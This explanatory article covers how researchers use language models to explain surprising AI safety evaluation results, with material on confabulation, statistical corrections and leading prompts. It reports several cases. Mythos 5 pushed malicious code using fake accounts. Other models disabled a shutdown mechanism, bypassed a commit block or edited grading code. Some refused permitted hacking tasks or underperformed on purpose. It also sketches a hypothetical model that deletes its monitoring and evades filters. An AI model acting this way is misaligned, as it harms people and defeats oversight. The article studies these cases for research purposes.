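# Using language models to explain surprising results in AI safety experiments

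## What happens when a language model is asked to explain a result

AI safety researchers spend much of their time running experiments on language models, the text-generating systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. They give a model a set of tasks, called an evaluation, to measure what it can do or how it behaves when it has a chance to do harm. A result that they did not expect and cannot yet explain is an *anomaly*. Researchers now often start by showing the anomaly to a language model and asking why it happened.

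Suppose a company runs two versions of a model through an evaluation that tempts the model to break a rule. The old version keeps the rule in 70 percent of runs and the new one in 92 percent, though nobody set out to change this. A researcher pastes a dozen transcripts into a chat window and asks why the new version does better. A *transcript* is the record of a run, consisting of the instructions, the model's messages and reasoning, and its tool calls and their outputs. Half a minute later, the language model answers that the new version reads its instructions more carefully, and it quotes some passages as examples. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes pasting a transcript into a chat interface and asking why the model failed as a way to build intuition and come up with hypotheses.

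The answer may be right, but the new version might instead have behaved well because it recognised the evaluation as a test, and the passages could look much the same in either case. A similar dispute arose in October 2026 between the company Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) describes a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026 during which Anthropic's model Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. Newer models behaved better, but according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the institute and the company disagree about whether this was because of improved training or awareness of being in an evaluation. The reason matters because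 only improved training gives much ground for expecting the same good behaviour outside a test.

### The data and the basic terms

Scores are the coarsest data these experiments produce, giving only a pass or fail on each task or a percentage over all of them. Transcripts contain far more detail, often including the *chain of thought*, the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers or acts. Training curves plot a quantity such as the model's error or reward over the course of training. Internal activations are the numbers that the network computes while it processes text, and researchers need special tools to interpret them. Researchers usually give the explaining model a handful of transcripts and a score or two. They often leave out the grading code or the list of changes to the training data between two versions, which may well contain the cause.

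The *studied model* is the system whose behaviour produced the anomaly. The *investigator model* is the language model the researcher asks to explain the anomaly, and it may be the studied model itself. The investigator model returns a *candidate explanation*, a proposed cause that nobody has tested. An *established cause* is one that has passed a test it could have failed.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a candidate explanation becoming an established one. The researchers asked Google's model Gemma 3 27B to explain a script containing a function, randomNum(max, min), that multiplies a random fraction by its first argument, rounds down and adds the second. With the arguments 10 and 2, it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses, giving 2 to 9 for this call. One candidate explanation was that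 the names "max" and "min" misled it. To test this, the researchers' pipeline renamed the two parameters "a" and "b", left the arithmetic alone and sampled 30 new responses. The error appeared in only one of them. This is a *counterfactual test*, which changes one feature of the situation, runs the studied model again and measures whether the behaviour changes. The result establishes that the names drive the error in this prompt, but not what happens inside the network or why training produced a model with this weakness.

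### One behaviour, many causes

Before any such test is run, a result fits too many explanations. A low score might mean that the model lacks the skill. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects other causes that evaluators have found by reading transcripts: missing tools, contradictory instructions, a model that refuses the task, a model that underperforms on purpose, and grading errors. One scoring bug made Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 look 16 percent weaker than it was. High scores can also mislead, because agents (models that act through tools over many steps) have found benchmark answers online and edited the code that grades their work.

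Kirgis and colleagues then checked τ-Bench Airline, a customer-service benchmark, and found errors or ambiguities in 25 of its 50 tasks. When they dropped those tasks, the average rate at which 13 models solved a task in all five attempts rose from 20.8 to 40.0 percent. Faults in the benchmark therefore caused much of the apparent unreliability that someone might have tried to explain.

Dubois and colleagues describe a case where the cause did lie in the model. They ran 40 hacking challenges ten times each, and performance was unexpectedly low. When they read a sample of low-scoring transcripts, they found that the model had declined key steps as "too dangerous" or stopped halfway, so at least part of the low performance came from refusal rather than a lack of skill.

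The problem gets worse when the explanation involves a model's motives. The essay *If we had a misalignment warning shot* states that "Behavior underdetermines motivation" and lists ten alarming behaviours for which researchers later found a harmless cause. In one, models working through maths problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, even after an instruction to allow the shutdown. Rajamanoharan and Nanda investigated this apparent self-preservation and found that the models were confused about whether finishing the problems or permitting the shutdown took priority. The behaviour disappeared once the prompt settled the question. The ten cases were chosen to make a point, so they can't be used to estimate how often alarming behaviour is harmless, but they do show that a sinister explanation and a harmless one can fit the same transcript.

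A little probability makes plain what this does to the answer in the chat window. For two possible causes A and B,

odds of A over B after reading = odds before reading × P(transcripts | A) / P(transcripts | B).

If both causes would have produced much the same transcripts, the last ratio is close to one, and reading the transcripts barely changes the odds. If an investigator model still confidently names A, its answer reflects what seemed likely before it read any data.

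### Why fluency is weak evidence

A convincing explanation is evidence that it is true only if the investigator model would have written a less convincing one had the cause been different. The model writes text that fits what the researcher showed it, and it has usually not observed the cause, so there is little reason to expect a false explanation to be less convincing.

*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) measured how often a model's changes to a system helped and how often its stated cause matched the measurements. Claude Opus 4.5 repeatedly saw measurements of a system, named the likely bottleneck, chose a change and saw the outcome. When it tuned a compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions, 72 percent of its changes helped, but its stated cause matched the measurements only 41 percent of the time. When it tuned the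 training of a small neural network, its stated cause matched 90 percent of the time, but only 60 percent of its changes helped. In one compiler run, the model credited its success to fewer cache misses (cases where the processor must wait for data from slower memory). The program ran up to 1.3 percent faster, but the cache-miss rate stayed between 22.17 and 22.18 percent throughout.

Chacón Sartori did not score how coherent the explanations were, because the required output format imposed an orderly chain of reasoning every time. A researcher reading answers in a chat window has the same problem, since the answers are orderly whether or not they are true. The figures are rough, because a measurement can move in the predicted direction by coincidence, and Chacón Sartori allows for an error of 10 to 15 points. The two tasks also differ in ways other than how much the model could observe.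 Chacón Sartori's preferred explanation is still the most likely one. In network training, the model had direct access to the loss and the gradients, while in compiler tuning it had only indirect evidence of what the processor was doing and relied instead on folklore about what makes programs slow.

Chacón Sartori borrows the philosopher Peter Lipton's distinction between "lovely" explanations, which are elegant and satisfying, and "likely" ones, which are probably true. People who judge an answer by how it reads are judging its loveliness.

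### Confabulation

Psychologists call it *confabulation* when someone sincerely gives a plausible but false account of why they did something. The term comes from work with patients with brain damage, but Nisbett and Wilson reported the best-known evidence about healthy people in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). They laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings, asked 52 passers-by which was the best quality, and then asked why. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, yet nobody mentioned position, and virtually everyone denied that it had mattered when the interviewer raised it.

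Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people answer such questions from general theories about what causes what. People expect a stocking's knit and sheerness to affect how much they like it, but not its place on a table. If so, outsiders with the same theories should give the same answers. Nisbett and Bellows tested this by having participants read a job applicant's file, judge the applicant on four qualities, and say how much each of five details had influenced them. Outsiders who never saw the file guessed how much each detail would matter. The correlations between the two groups' answers ranged from .77 to .99. Participants' reports correlated with the real influences at .94 for judgments of intelligence, where everyone knows what ought to count, but at −.31 for how much they liked the applicant.

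Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, argued that participants in these studies may have been responding to cues about what the experimenters expected, and that agreement between participants and outsiders is a confounded test of whether participants have inside knowledge. Nisbett and Wilson granted that shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. More recently, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objected that the stocking study concerns the causes of a decision, which were never the proper object of introspection. These are serious objections to a thesis about introspection, but they are less damaging to the modest point that matters for language models, which is that an answer to a "why" question can come from plausibility alone, and that such an answer will be right mainly when the true cause happens to be the plausible one.

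Chacón Sartori speaks only of a "structural analog" of confabulation, which seems about right. The comparison doesn't require a language model to believe its explanation. An investigator model resembles the outsiders more than the shoppers, since it works from a description of someone else's behaviour and from general knowledge of what usually causes such behaviour. Whether a model is better placed to explain its own behaviour is still disputed. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) found in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that a model's own explanations predict its behaviour better than other models' explanations do, while Karvonen and colleagues, using a different test, found no sign of inside knowledge. Unlike the shoppers and the outsiders, an investigator model can also be given the means to run experiments, and then it no longer has to rely on plausibility.

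### Four ways a suggestion fails

*The pattern is chance.* Any two batches of transcripts differ in many small ways, and some of those differences will correlate with the score by chance. Language models also have quirks that nobody can explain. Karvonen and colleagues mention a story whose main character changed from Sarah to Anna after minor edits to the prompt. An investigator model can still offer an explanation for such differences. The result is a *confabulated pattern*, a regularity that the model reports and explains even though it is absent from the data or present only by chance.

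The wording of a question can influence the answer. In another of Nisbett and Wilson's studies, a power saw ran in the hallway while people watched a film. The experimenter then apologised for the noise and asked whether it had affected their ratings of the film. Fifty-five percent said it had lowered at least one rating, though the noise had no detectable effect. An investigator model is in a similar position when it gets a *leading prompt*, one whose wording suggests which answer the researcher expects or wants, such as "Did the new safety training cause this?"

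*The true cause is missing from the list.* Claude Opus 4.5 once fabricated web search results after testers fed it fake defamatory material about Anthropic. Someone listing possible causes might write down deception, loyalty to the company and plain error. According to *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, Anthropic's investigation found that the model took the material for a prompt injection (an attack through planted text), which its training had taught it to ignore. Ranking the three listed causes, however carefully, would not have turned up this one.

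*The explanation is partly right but leads to wrong predictions.* This failure is the hardest to detect from the transcripts, because they support the explanation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reran the July incident in simulation and found that the model frequently reasoned that the people it targeted were simulated too. One possible explanation is that it attacked because it thought they weren't real. If so, it should hold back when it recognises that people are real. But it frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people.

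A language model's explanation can leave a careful reader worse off than no explanation. When Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain their own behaviour, the explanations helped weak models predict how the studied model would respond to a changed prompt, but misled strong models with confident, specific predictions that were often wrong.

### Suggesting and settling

How much this matters depends on what the researcher does with the answer. If the researcher adds it to a list of things to test, a wrong answer wastes one test. Testing can be cheap. Karvonen and colleagues estimate that a complete automated investigation, with 5 to 15 counterfactual experiments, costs one or two dollars. Models are also often good at suggesting explanations. In four published cases, researchers had used an interpretability tool, which reads a network's activations, to find the cause of a model's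 odd behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues found that Claude Opus could guess the cause in each case from a description of the behaviour alone. In one case, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data contained prompts translated into English alongside answers left in the original language.

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* includes an investigation that separates proposing an explanation from testing it. The model Kimi K2 Thinking had to commit a change to a software library, but old errors in the library blocked the commit. In 13 percent of runs, the model bypassed the block in violation of its instructions. Its chain of thought contained remarks such as "Fixing the errors would be a lot of work", so the investigators considered laziness as a possible explanation. If that was right, the model should bypass the block less often when there were fewer errors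 to fix, and it did. The investigators also considered whether the model had misunderstood the task and thought it should leave the errors alone. In that case, it should sometimes have said so when asked about the situation in the third person, but it never did.

If the investigators had stopped at the remark, they would have reached the same verdict on much weaker evidence, and readers of the write-up could not have told the difference. Letting an investigator model settle a question is dangerous because its errors enter the record, where other people build on them. The same essay describes a hypothetical model that deletes the code monitoring it. If the model was confused, a simple filter that holds destructive commands for a user's approval should be enough. If it meant to escape oversight, it will find a way round the filter, and a company that had accepted a chat model's answer that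 it was confused would have installed the wrong defence. Dubois and colleagues accordingly treat exploration of transcripts, with or without a language model, as insufficient for rigorous evidence, and Kirgis and colleagues advise against making causal claims without an experiment or something close to one.

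## Checking that there is something to explain

A researcher needs to know that a score really changed before asking why. A language model asked to find a pattern in noise will often report one, and a plausible explanation makes a chance result harder to doubt.

Adam Kucharski's *The era of the statisticAIn?* shows how easily a language model can find and explain a pattern in noise. Kucharski simulated 100 people with five demographic characteristics and six behavioural indicators, all random noise, and asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, whether the data held any interesting patterns. Within minutes, Claude reported that people with more education had fewer leisure activities a month (p = 0.019). A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if only chance is at work, and researchers conventionally treat values below 0.05 as statistically significant. Claude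 also drew a graph and suggested that a slight upturn among postgraduates might reflect flexible schedules. Kucharski then asked whether the analysis was robust, given how many comparisons it had made. Claude counted about 25 tests, adjusted the p-value to 0.475 to account for them, and withdrew the finding.

In a new session on the same data, Claude produced three more findings. Women reported 12.4 leisure activities a month, compared with 5.8 for men (p = 0.0001). More screen time was associated with fewer daily steps among young people but more among people over 70, and with more steps among professionals but fewer among the unemployed. Claude offered an explanation for each finding, suggesting, for example, that screen use among older adults might be a sign of general engagement.

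The p-value of 0.0001 is odd. Multiplied by 25, it is still 0.0025, so the adjustment that ruled out the first session's finding would not have ruled out this one. Perhaps the simulated data were an unlucky draw, or the second session ran far more tests or used one poorly suited to the data. In any of these cases, simulating another 100 people would very probably have made the gap between men and women disappear.

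### Agents on data with no effect

Two sessions on one dataset can't show how often this happens. Larger experiments are more reassuring about narrow questions than about open-ended searches.

In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) took 11 published datasets, each with a yes-or-no research question, and shuffled every column separately, which destroys any relationship between the columns. GPT-5.2-Codex, a coding agent from OpenAI, analysed each shuffled dataset 100 times and answered on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). Its average answer ranged from 7 to 32 across the datasets, so it was mostly right. Its task was easier than Claude's in Kucharski's trial, because it had one question to answer instead of a whole dataset to search, and it had instructions to take statistical significance into account.

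Some runs still ended in a confident yes. When asked whether having children reduces extramarital affairs, the agent got p-values of 0.78 and 0.87, which are no evidence of an effect, but answered 80. On a question about how children copy others, nearly all its tests came out negative, but it based its answer of 70 on some differences between sites. Asking for a confidence estimate helped little. A second agent reviewed each analysis and estimated how often a repeat would come out more positive, but on shuffled data the correlation between its estimates and the actual frequency was only 0.18.

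Older agents had similar trouble on some benchmarks. In *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested several on shuffled data with a tolerated error rate of 10 percent. On a benchmark drawn mostly from the social sciences and biology, a simple agent that wrote its own analysis code wrongly confirmed 14.5 percent of hypotheses, and 24.8 percent when it ran on OpenAI's reasoning model o1. On two sets of genetics questions, the same agents had error rates of 2 percent or less. The researchers' own system stayed close to the 10 percent limit on all the benchmarks, and its failures most often came from misreading a p-value.

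He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration*, measured how much trying different analyses increases false positives. They took records from real databases, including racing results and beer ratings, randomly assigned a "treatment" that did nothing, and asked 11 language models whether it had an effect. Each model analysed 240 such experiments. It had ten rounds to revise its analysis, saw the estimate and p-value each time, and chose which analysis to report. The models reported a significant effect in 11.1 percent of experiments, compared with the 5 percent expected by chance. Their first analyses, chosen before they saw any results, gave false positives 7.5 percent of the time, so searching for a better analysis accounts for only part of the excess.

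In the experiment closest to safety research, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models look for patterns in other models' behaviour (*Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*). The tasks included finding dishes for which a model writes longer recipes in French than in English, and prompts for which an image generator draws too many right-handed people. They tried five methods in which an agent judges for itself which patterns are real, then retested every reported pattern with 100 new queries. On the text tasks, the *false discovery rate*, which is the expected share of reported findings that are false, averaged 27 percent for an agent that kept a research log and chose each query based on earlier answers, and 93 percent for simply asking the studied model about itself. On the image tasks, all five methods averaged between 51 and 67 percent. A researcher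 who accepted such a list without retesting it would usually accept more false patterns than real ones.

### Counting the comparisons

The arithmetic behind Kucharski's first session is short. If each test has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, then for 25 independent tests

P(at least one false finding) = 1 − 0.95²⁵ ≈ 0.72.

Tests on the same data usually overlap, which tends to lower the chance of a false finding. Ten independent analyses would have produced a false finding 40 percent of the time, but the ten rounds in the experiment by He and colleagues produced one only 11 percent of the time, partly because analyses of the same outcomes mostly agree.

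When an investigator model reads two batches of transcripts, people may not know how many comparisons it made. It can compare length, tone, refusals, tool use and many other features, then mention only the one that differed. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026), a report on using an agent to analyse randomised product trials, points out that analysts' time used to limit such searches but no longer does. In some sessions, the agent recommended removing data from unfavourable days.

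Suppose that the old version of a model refuses 12 of 200 harmless requests and the new version refuses 24 of 200. A standard test for two proportions gives p ≈ 0.036. If the researcher had set out to measure only refusals, this would be moderate evidence of a real increase. But suppose an investigator model had searched 20 categories of behaviour and refusals were the most striking difference it found. If nothing had really changed and the categories were independent, the chance that at least one would give p ≤ 0.036 is 1 − 0.964²⁰, or about 52 percent. The difference in refusals is then weak evidence of a real change, and not enough to justify looking for an explanation.

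The *Bonferroni correction* divides the threshold by the number of tests, or equivalently multiplies each p-value by that number. With 20 tests, the threshold falls from 0.05 to 0.0025, or the p-value for refusals rises from 0.036 to 0.72. The correction keeps the chance of even one false finding below 5 percent, whether or not the tests are independent, but it discards many real effects.

Benjamini and Hochberg proposed a more lenient procedure in 1995, which limits the false discovery rate instead. The researcher sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank k for which

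p₍ₖ₎ ≤ (k / m) × q,

where q is the false discovery rate they are willing to tolerate, and accepts the k smallest. With 20 tests and q = 0.05, the thresholds run 0.0025, 0.005, 0.0075, 0.010 and so on. If the four smallest p-values were 0.001, 0.004, 0.006 and 0.009 and the rest were large, Bonferroni would keep only the first, while Benjamini–Hochberg would keep all four. The refusal result fails here too, unless most of the other categories shifted about as much. The procedure's usual guarantee doesn't cover every way in which tests can depend on one another, so Madras and colleagues used a variant that does.

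A multiple-testing correction more lenient than Bonferroni suits a search for leads, where a false lead takes little effort to test. Bonferroni is better when a release decision depends on a single claim. Both corrections require counting every test that was run.

### Keeping data aside

*Held-out data* are data that researchers set aside while forming explanations and use only for testing. If an investigator model reads half the transcripts and proposes that refusals rose, the researcher tests that one claim on the other half and doesn't need to count how many features the model examined. All runs of the same prompt should go in the same half. They resemble one another, so a quirk of that prompt would otherwise appear in both halves and could be mistaken for confirmation.

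Madras and colleagues tried this on the five judgement-based methods. They spent half of each method's queries on finding patterns and half on retesting them, then applied their variant of the correction. The false discovery rate fell to 2 percent or less on the text tasks and to between 7 and 19 percent on the image tasks, but the methods found 36 percent fewer true patterns on average. This loss is avoidable. Their own method, DISCO, tests each pattern during the search and stops testing unpromising ones early. With the same number of queries, it found about seven true patterns per run on both kinds of task, while none of the judgement-based methods averaged much more than four.

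If a claim fails on held-out data and the investigator model sees the results before proposing another, the next claim needs new data. He and colleagues turned this into a rule for data that arrive in batches: fix the analysis of each batch before revealing its outcomes, and let those outcomes influence only the analysis of later batches. Under this rule the false-positive rate was 6.8 percent. When the researchers reran the analyses that the models had proposed under the rule on the complete data and picked the most significant, the rate went back up to between 8.8 and 12.1 percent, depending on the model.

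Setting data aside can reduce precision when data are scarce. In the same study, reserving three of the ten batches for the search left the final estimates less precise than no search at all. People who study language models can usually collect more data by running the model again, but the new batch needs to be large enough. If the refusal rate really had doubled from 6 to 12 percent, another 200 runs of each version would reach p < 0.05 only about 55 percent of the time, while 500 of each would do so about 90 percent of the time.

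### Faults in the measurement

Significance tests can't rule out that the measurement itself produced a difference. A broken tool or a scoring error recurs in every rerun, and the difference it produces will pass any significance test if the sample is large enough.

*Assuring Agent Safety Evaluations By Analysing Transcripts* (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, counts such faults. The institute ran nine models from two developers on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, hacking exercises in which the agent must find a hidden string called the flag. Each model attempted each task ten times, which produced 6,390 transcripts. The scores looked unremarkable: newer models solved more tasks, and the newest from each developer solved 55 percent of them at least once.

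Staff first read a sample of failed attempts from ten tasks, looking for signs of bugs or of models performing below their full ability. They then counted messages and tool calls across all the transcripts, searched for telltale phrases, and had a judge model, GPT-4.1, label the messages in a subset.

| What the institute looked for | What it found |
|---|---|
| Outright refusal | About 30% of one model's transcripts; a stock refusal in 10% of another's, and a usage-policy warning in 31% |
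| Giving up partway, for instance by calling the task impossible or asking the user for help | 20–60% of messages from three models |
| Messages without a tool call | Three models called a tool in fewer than 75% of their messages; close to 100% is ideal |
| Reasoning mode left unused | Two models barely used it, although the institute had set it to "high" |
| Tools that didn't work | Every model could call every tool, with very few malformed calls |
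| Broken grading or a lucky first guess | No transcript was short enough to suggest either |

The model in the first row that refused most often, which the institute calls B4, had a cluster of transcripts about 800 messages long. In these, 95 percent of its messages were some version of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that", usually typed into the tool for submitting flags. It called that tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts. The institute concluded that it couldn't say whether B4 could solve the tasks it had refused. The evaluation therefore hadn't established that B4 was weak at hacking, so it would have been premature to give an investigator model B4's score and ask it to explain that weakness.

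Truncated runs are harder to spot in a score. An attempt ended only when the agent submitted the right flag, filled its context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) or used 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Every failed run therefore hit a limit, whether the model had been stuck for hours, close to a solution or refusing from the start.

In its review, the institute only spot-checked GPT-4.1's labels and didn't rerun the evaluation with the faults repaired, so nobody knows how much the scores would have risen. The review does show the value of using more than one method. A plain keyword search found policy warnings in 31 percent of the transcripts from the newest model by B4's developer. The judge model, which read only some of the transcripts and looked for particular statements, flagged almost nothing in that model. Dubois and colleagues describe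 a seven-step procedure for analysing logs more systematically.

### The order of the checks

*Rerunning with new samples* comes first because it takes little effort and eliminates many anomalies. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, found that their studies commonly report results from a single random seed as if they were representative. The studied model has to produce new outputs, because reanalysing the old ones proves little. In *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (2026), Claude analysed records of eye patients in independent sessions. In all six sessions that used two of its modes to plan and run the analysis, it made the same mistake at the boundary of a category and lost the same 184 cases.

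If the difference survives, the researcher should next inspect the scorer, because no correction can fix a score that measures the wrong thing. This means reading the grading code along with passing and failing transcripts from both versions. If a judge model did the scoring, the choice of model and prompt is part of the measurement. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) examined comparisons with no true difference and found that, in 94.4 percent of them, at least one combination of labelling model and prompt produced a significant result. A researcher who tries several judge prompts and keeps the one that shows the effect is also searching for a positive result.

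Then the researcher can *count the comparisons*, including those from abandoned sessions. The session's code and logs are a better source than the investigator model's own tally. The company behind the product trials now audits completed sessions for searches across metrics or time windows, data dropped after the fact, and experiments extended after someone saw the results. When counting is unrealistic, as it often is with transcripts, the researcher can instead mix the two batches, split them at random into two piles and ask the investigator model why the piles differ. If the model answers just as confidently as it did for the real batches, its explanation of those deserves little weight. *TruthInsightBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI research agents, gives credit for this kind of no-signal control.

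The last step before asking for an explanation is to set aside data to test it with. This has to happen before the investigator model sees any transcripts, because a transcript used to form an explanation can't serve as an independent test of it.

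## Wording the question and choosing what the model sees

Once a difference has survived the checks, the researcher writes a question about it. Suppose a new version of a coding model leaves the tests failing in 60 of 200 runs, compared with 24 of 200 for the old version, and the researcher asks an investigator model, "Why did the model sabotage the task?" The word "sabotage" assumes that the model failed on purpose, which is the main thing the investigator model needs to determine from the transcripts. An answer that fits the question names a motive, such as avoiding work or resisting instructions. To suggest a timeout in the testing tool instead, the investigator model would have to reject the question's premise.

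Models often fail to reject a question with a false premise. *The Yes-Bias in LLM Reasoning* describes maths problems built to contradict themselves, so that no correct solution exists. GPT-5.2, set to high reasoning effort, accepted the false premise about 36 percent of the time. A false claim of sabotage may be harder to detect than a contradiction in the text of a problem, because the transcript may contain nothing that rules it out.

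*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to adjust its answers to fit what the user seems to believe or want. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (Allen and Peterson, 2026) suggests that training on human ratings may cause it, because raters who like answers that match their expectations train the model to give them. A leading prompt can encourage sycophancy by assuming something unproven, or by stating what the researcher believes or which result the researcher wants.

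| Cue | Leading prompt | Neutral version |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in assumption | Why did the model sabotage the task? | The tests failed after the model's last edit in these runs. What could have caused this, inside or outside the model? |
| Stated belief | I think the new safety training made the model timid. Why does it refuse more often? | Refusals of harmless requests rose from 6 to 12 percent between two versions. What could explain this? |
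| Stated wish | I want to show that the new training reduced cheating. Use these transcripts to show it. | I want to find out whether the new training changed how often the model cheats. Use these transcripts to estimate the effect. |

The last pair follows prompts that Allen and Peterson tested. The other two neutral versions are proposals, and nobody has measured how much they help.

### Stated beliefs did little

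Telling an agent what to believe about a hypothesis has had surprisingly little effect on its conclusions. The most detailed test is in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026). Earlier, 73 teams of human researchers had used the same dataset to test whether more immigration reduces public support for social policy, and their results differed widely. Alizadeh and colleagues gave this dataset and question to Claude Code and Codex and ran each agent 20 times under each of three prompts. In every run, the agent planned the study, wrote and ran the code, and wrote up a conclusion.

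With a neutral prompt, the agents did much the same as people. Claude Code produced 1,058 estimates over its 20 runs and Codex produced 359, while 20 randomly chosen human teams produced 342. In all three groups, most estimates were statistically indistinguishable from zero. Claude Code concluded that the data supported the hypothesis in 2 of its 20 runs, and Codex did so in 3.

The second prompt told the agent it was a social scientist who believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policy and therefore favoured tougher immigration laws. The average estimate hardly moved, from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations for both agents. Verdicts of support rose from 2 to 5 for Claude Code and from 3 to 4 for Codex, changes too small to distinguish from chance with 20 runs. The human teams most opposed to immigration had an average estimate of −0.013, against −0.001 for neutral teams,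 although both groups declared support equally rarely (2 teams of 24).

The belief did seem to change the agents' methods. Claude Code included more countries and used simpler statistical models, while Codex kept roughly the same countries and made its models more complex. Alizadeh and colleagues call this a reorganisation of the analysis, but they compared 193 separate choices and found no statistically detectable shift in any one of them. Some of the reorganisation may therefore be ordinary variation between runs.

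Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, found the same weak effect in a much larger experiment. They collected 4,946 runs from four models on three questions: whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players, whether AI assistance slows programmers down, and whether people who watch more television news hold more consistent political views. In one prompt, they told the model that it suspected the hypothesis was false. In another, they told it that it was already convinced the hypothesis was true, and that the analysis was the last evidence needed for a paper in a top journal. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis differed only modestly between the two prompts.

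Both experiments attributed the belief to the agent, whereas a researcher in a chat window usually writes "I think", which may affect the answers differently. AISI has built prompts that could test this. They present the same content as a question and as ten kinds of non-question, which vary in certainty (a statement, a belief or a conviction) and in whether the view is attributed to "I" or "the user". A researcher who suspects that a phrase is affecting the answers could test it with a small set of similar variants.

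### Instructions to find support did a lot

The third prompt in the immigration experiment told the agents to try alternative defensible analyses and "select the results that most closely align with the hypothesis". Claude Code then judged the hypothesis supported in 18 of 20 runs, up from 2. Its estimates changed far less. The share that were negative and statistically significant, as the hypothesis predicts, rose from 18.7 to 26.0 percent, with overlapping confidence intervals. Codex's verdicts changed little, with support rising from 3 runs to 5.

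Alizadeh and colleagues divide an analysis into two layers. The *design layer* contains the choices that produce the estimates, such as what to measure, which cases to include and which statistical model to fit. The *verdict layer* is the step from the estimates to a claim. It might follow a rule such as "the data support the hypothesis if at least four of six estimates are negative and significant". In an investigation of refusals, counting them belongs to the design layer, and the conclusion "the safety training caused the increase" belongs to the verdict layer. A colleague who rechecked only the counts would not notice if that conclusion came from the prompt.

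Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the change in Claude Code's verdicts mainly to the lack of a stated rule for reaching a verdict. Under the neutral prompt, 11 of its 20 plans stated such a rule. Under the instruction to find support, only 8 did, and at least 10 of the 12 runs without a rule ended in support.

Judging by their numbers, this seems to be only part of the cause. 18 runs ended in support and only 12 lacked a rule, so at least 6 of the 8 runs with a rule ended in support. Under the neutral prompt, none of the 11 runs with a rule did. The number of write-ups that quoted a rule from the plan fell from 10 to 2, and three runs loosened or stretched their criterion. Writing down a rule therefore gives little protection if the model that wrote it also decides whether to apply it. A researcher or a short script can apply the rule instead.

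Bertran and colleagues also found that support for the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher, depending on the dataset, under their most confirmation-seeking prompt than under the sceptical one. Their confirmation-seeking prompts went well beyond an ordinary leading question. They told the model to search exhaustively for favourable analyses, use one-sided tests and skip corrections for multiple comparisons. The strongest version also told it not to mention this in the report. P-values also fell on the questions about referees and programmers, so the instructions affected the design layer as well as the verdicts.

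A second model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, audited every run in this experiment. It rejected 53 and 57 percent of runs under the two confirmation-seeking prompts, compared with 21 to 23 percent under the others. Removing the rejected runs narrowed the gap in conclusions but didn't close it. Each remaining analysis was defensible on its own, and an auditor who reads only one can't see that the prompt influenced the model's choice.

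### A short wish can be enough

Allen and Peterson used much milder wording, and it still changed the models' estimates. They simulated prices at 50 hospitals, some of which had merged, so they knew the true effects. The merger eventually raised prices by 7 to 10 percent in three departments and had no effect in the other three. They asked 14 models either to determine the effect, to show that merged hospitals raised prices, or to show that they did not. They also used a second version of the data, relabelled as shop revenues, and collected 2,160 responses in total.

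When the prompt asked the models to show that prices had not risen, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 all reported much smaller effects than they did with the neutral prompt. They were also among the most accurate models when the prompt was neutral, and Allen and Peterson conclude that more accurate models tend to be less resistant to pressure. This conclusion is less well established than the drop in the estimates, because Allen and Peterson's resistance score divides the drop by the neutral estimate and so becomes erratic for a model whose neutral estimate is close to zero.

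One sentence changed the estimates here, while a longer instruction hardly changed Claude Code's in the immigration experiment, probably because the researchers counted different things. Alizadeh and colleagues counted every estimate that an agent computed, including those it ignored in its conclusion. Allen and Peterson recorded the effect that a model reported in its answer. If a model runs several analyses and picks the one with the most welcome result, that choice affects the verdict in Alizadeh and colleagues' experiment and the estimate in Allen and Peterson's.

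"I want to show" was also more than a wish, because it was followed by an instruction to use the data to show it. None of these experiments tests a hope stated without such an instruction, such as "it would be great if the training had worked", so it's safest to leave such hopes out of the prompt until someone does.

### Respectable requests

Openly asking a model for a particular result can be less dangerous than making a request that sounds like good practice. In *Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?* (2026), Asher, Malzahn and colleagues ran 640 sessions in which the two agents reanalysed four published political science datasets with null or near-null results. They combined two descriptions of the research with four levels of pressure to find an effect. Balani and Panda (2026) summarise the results in *Reporting Under Pressure*. The agents' estimates stayed stable under ordinary prompts,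 and the agents refused explicit requests for significant results, calling them scientific misconduct. But when the prompt presented the search for such results as a way of reporting uncertainty, the agents systematically tried alternative analyses and produced inflated estimates. The inflation was larger where the study design left more choices open.

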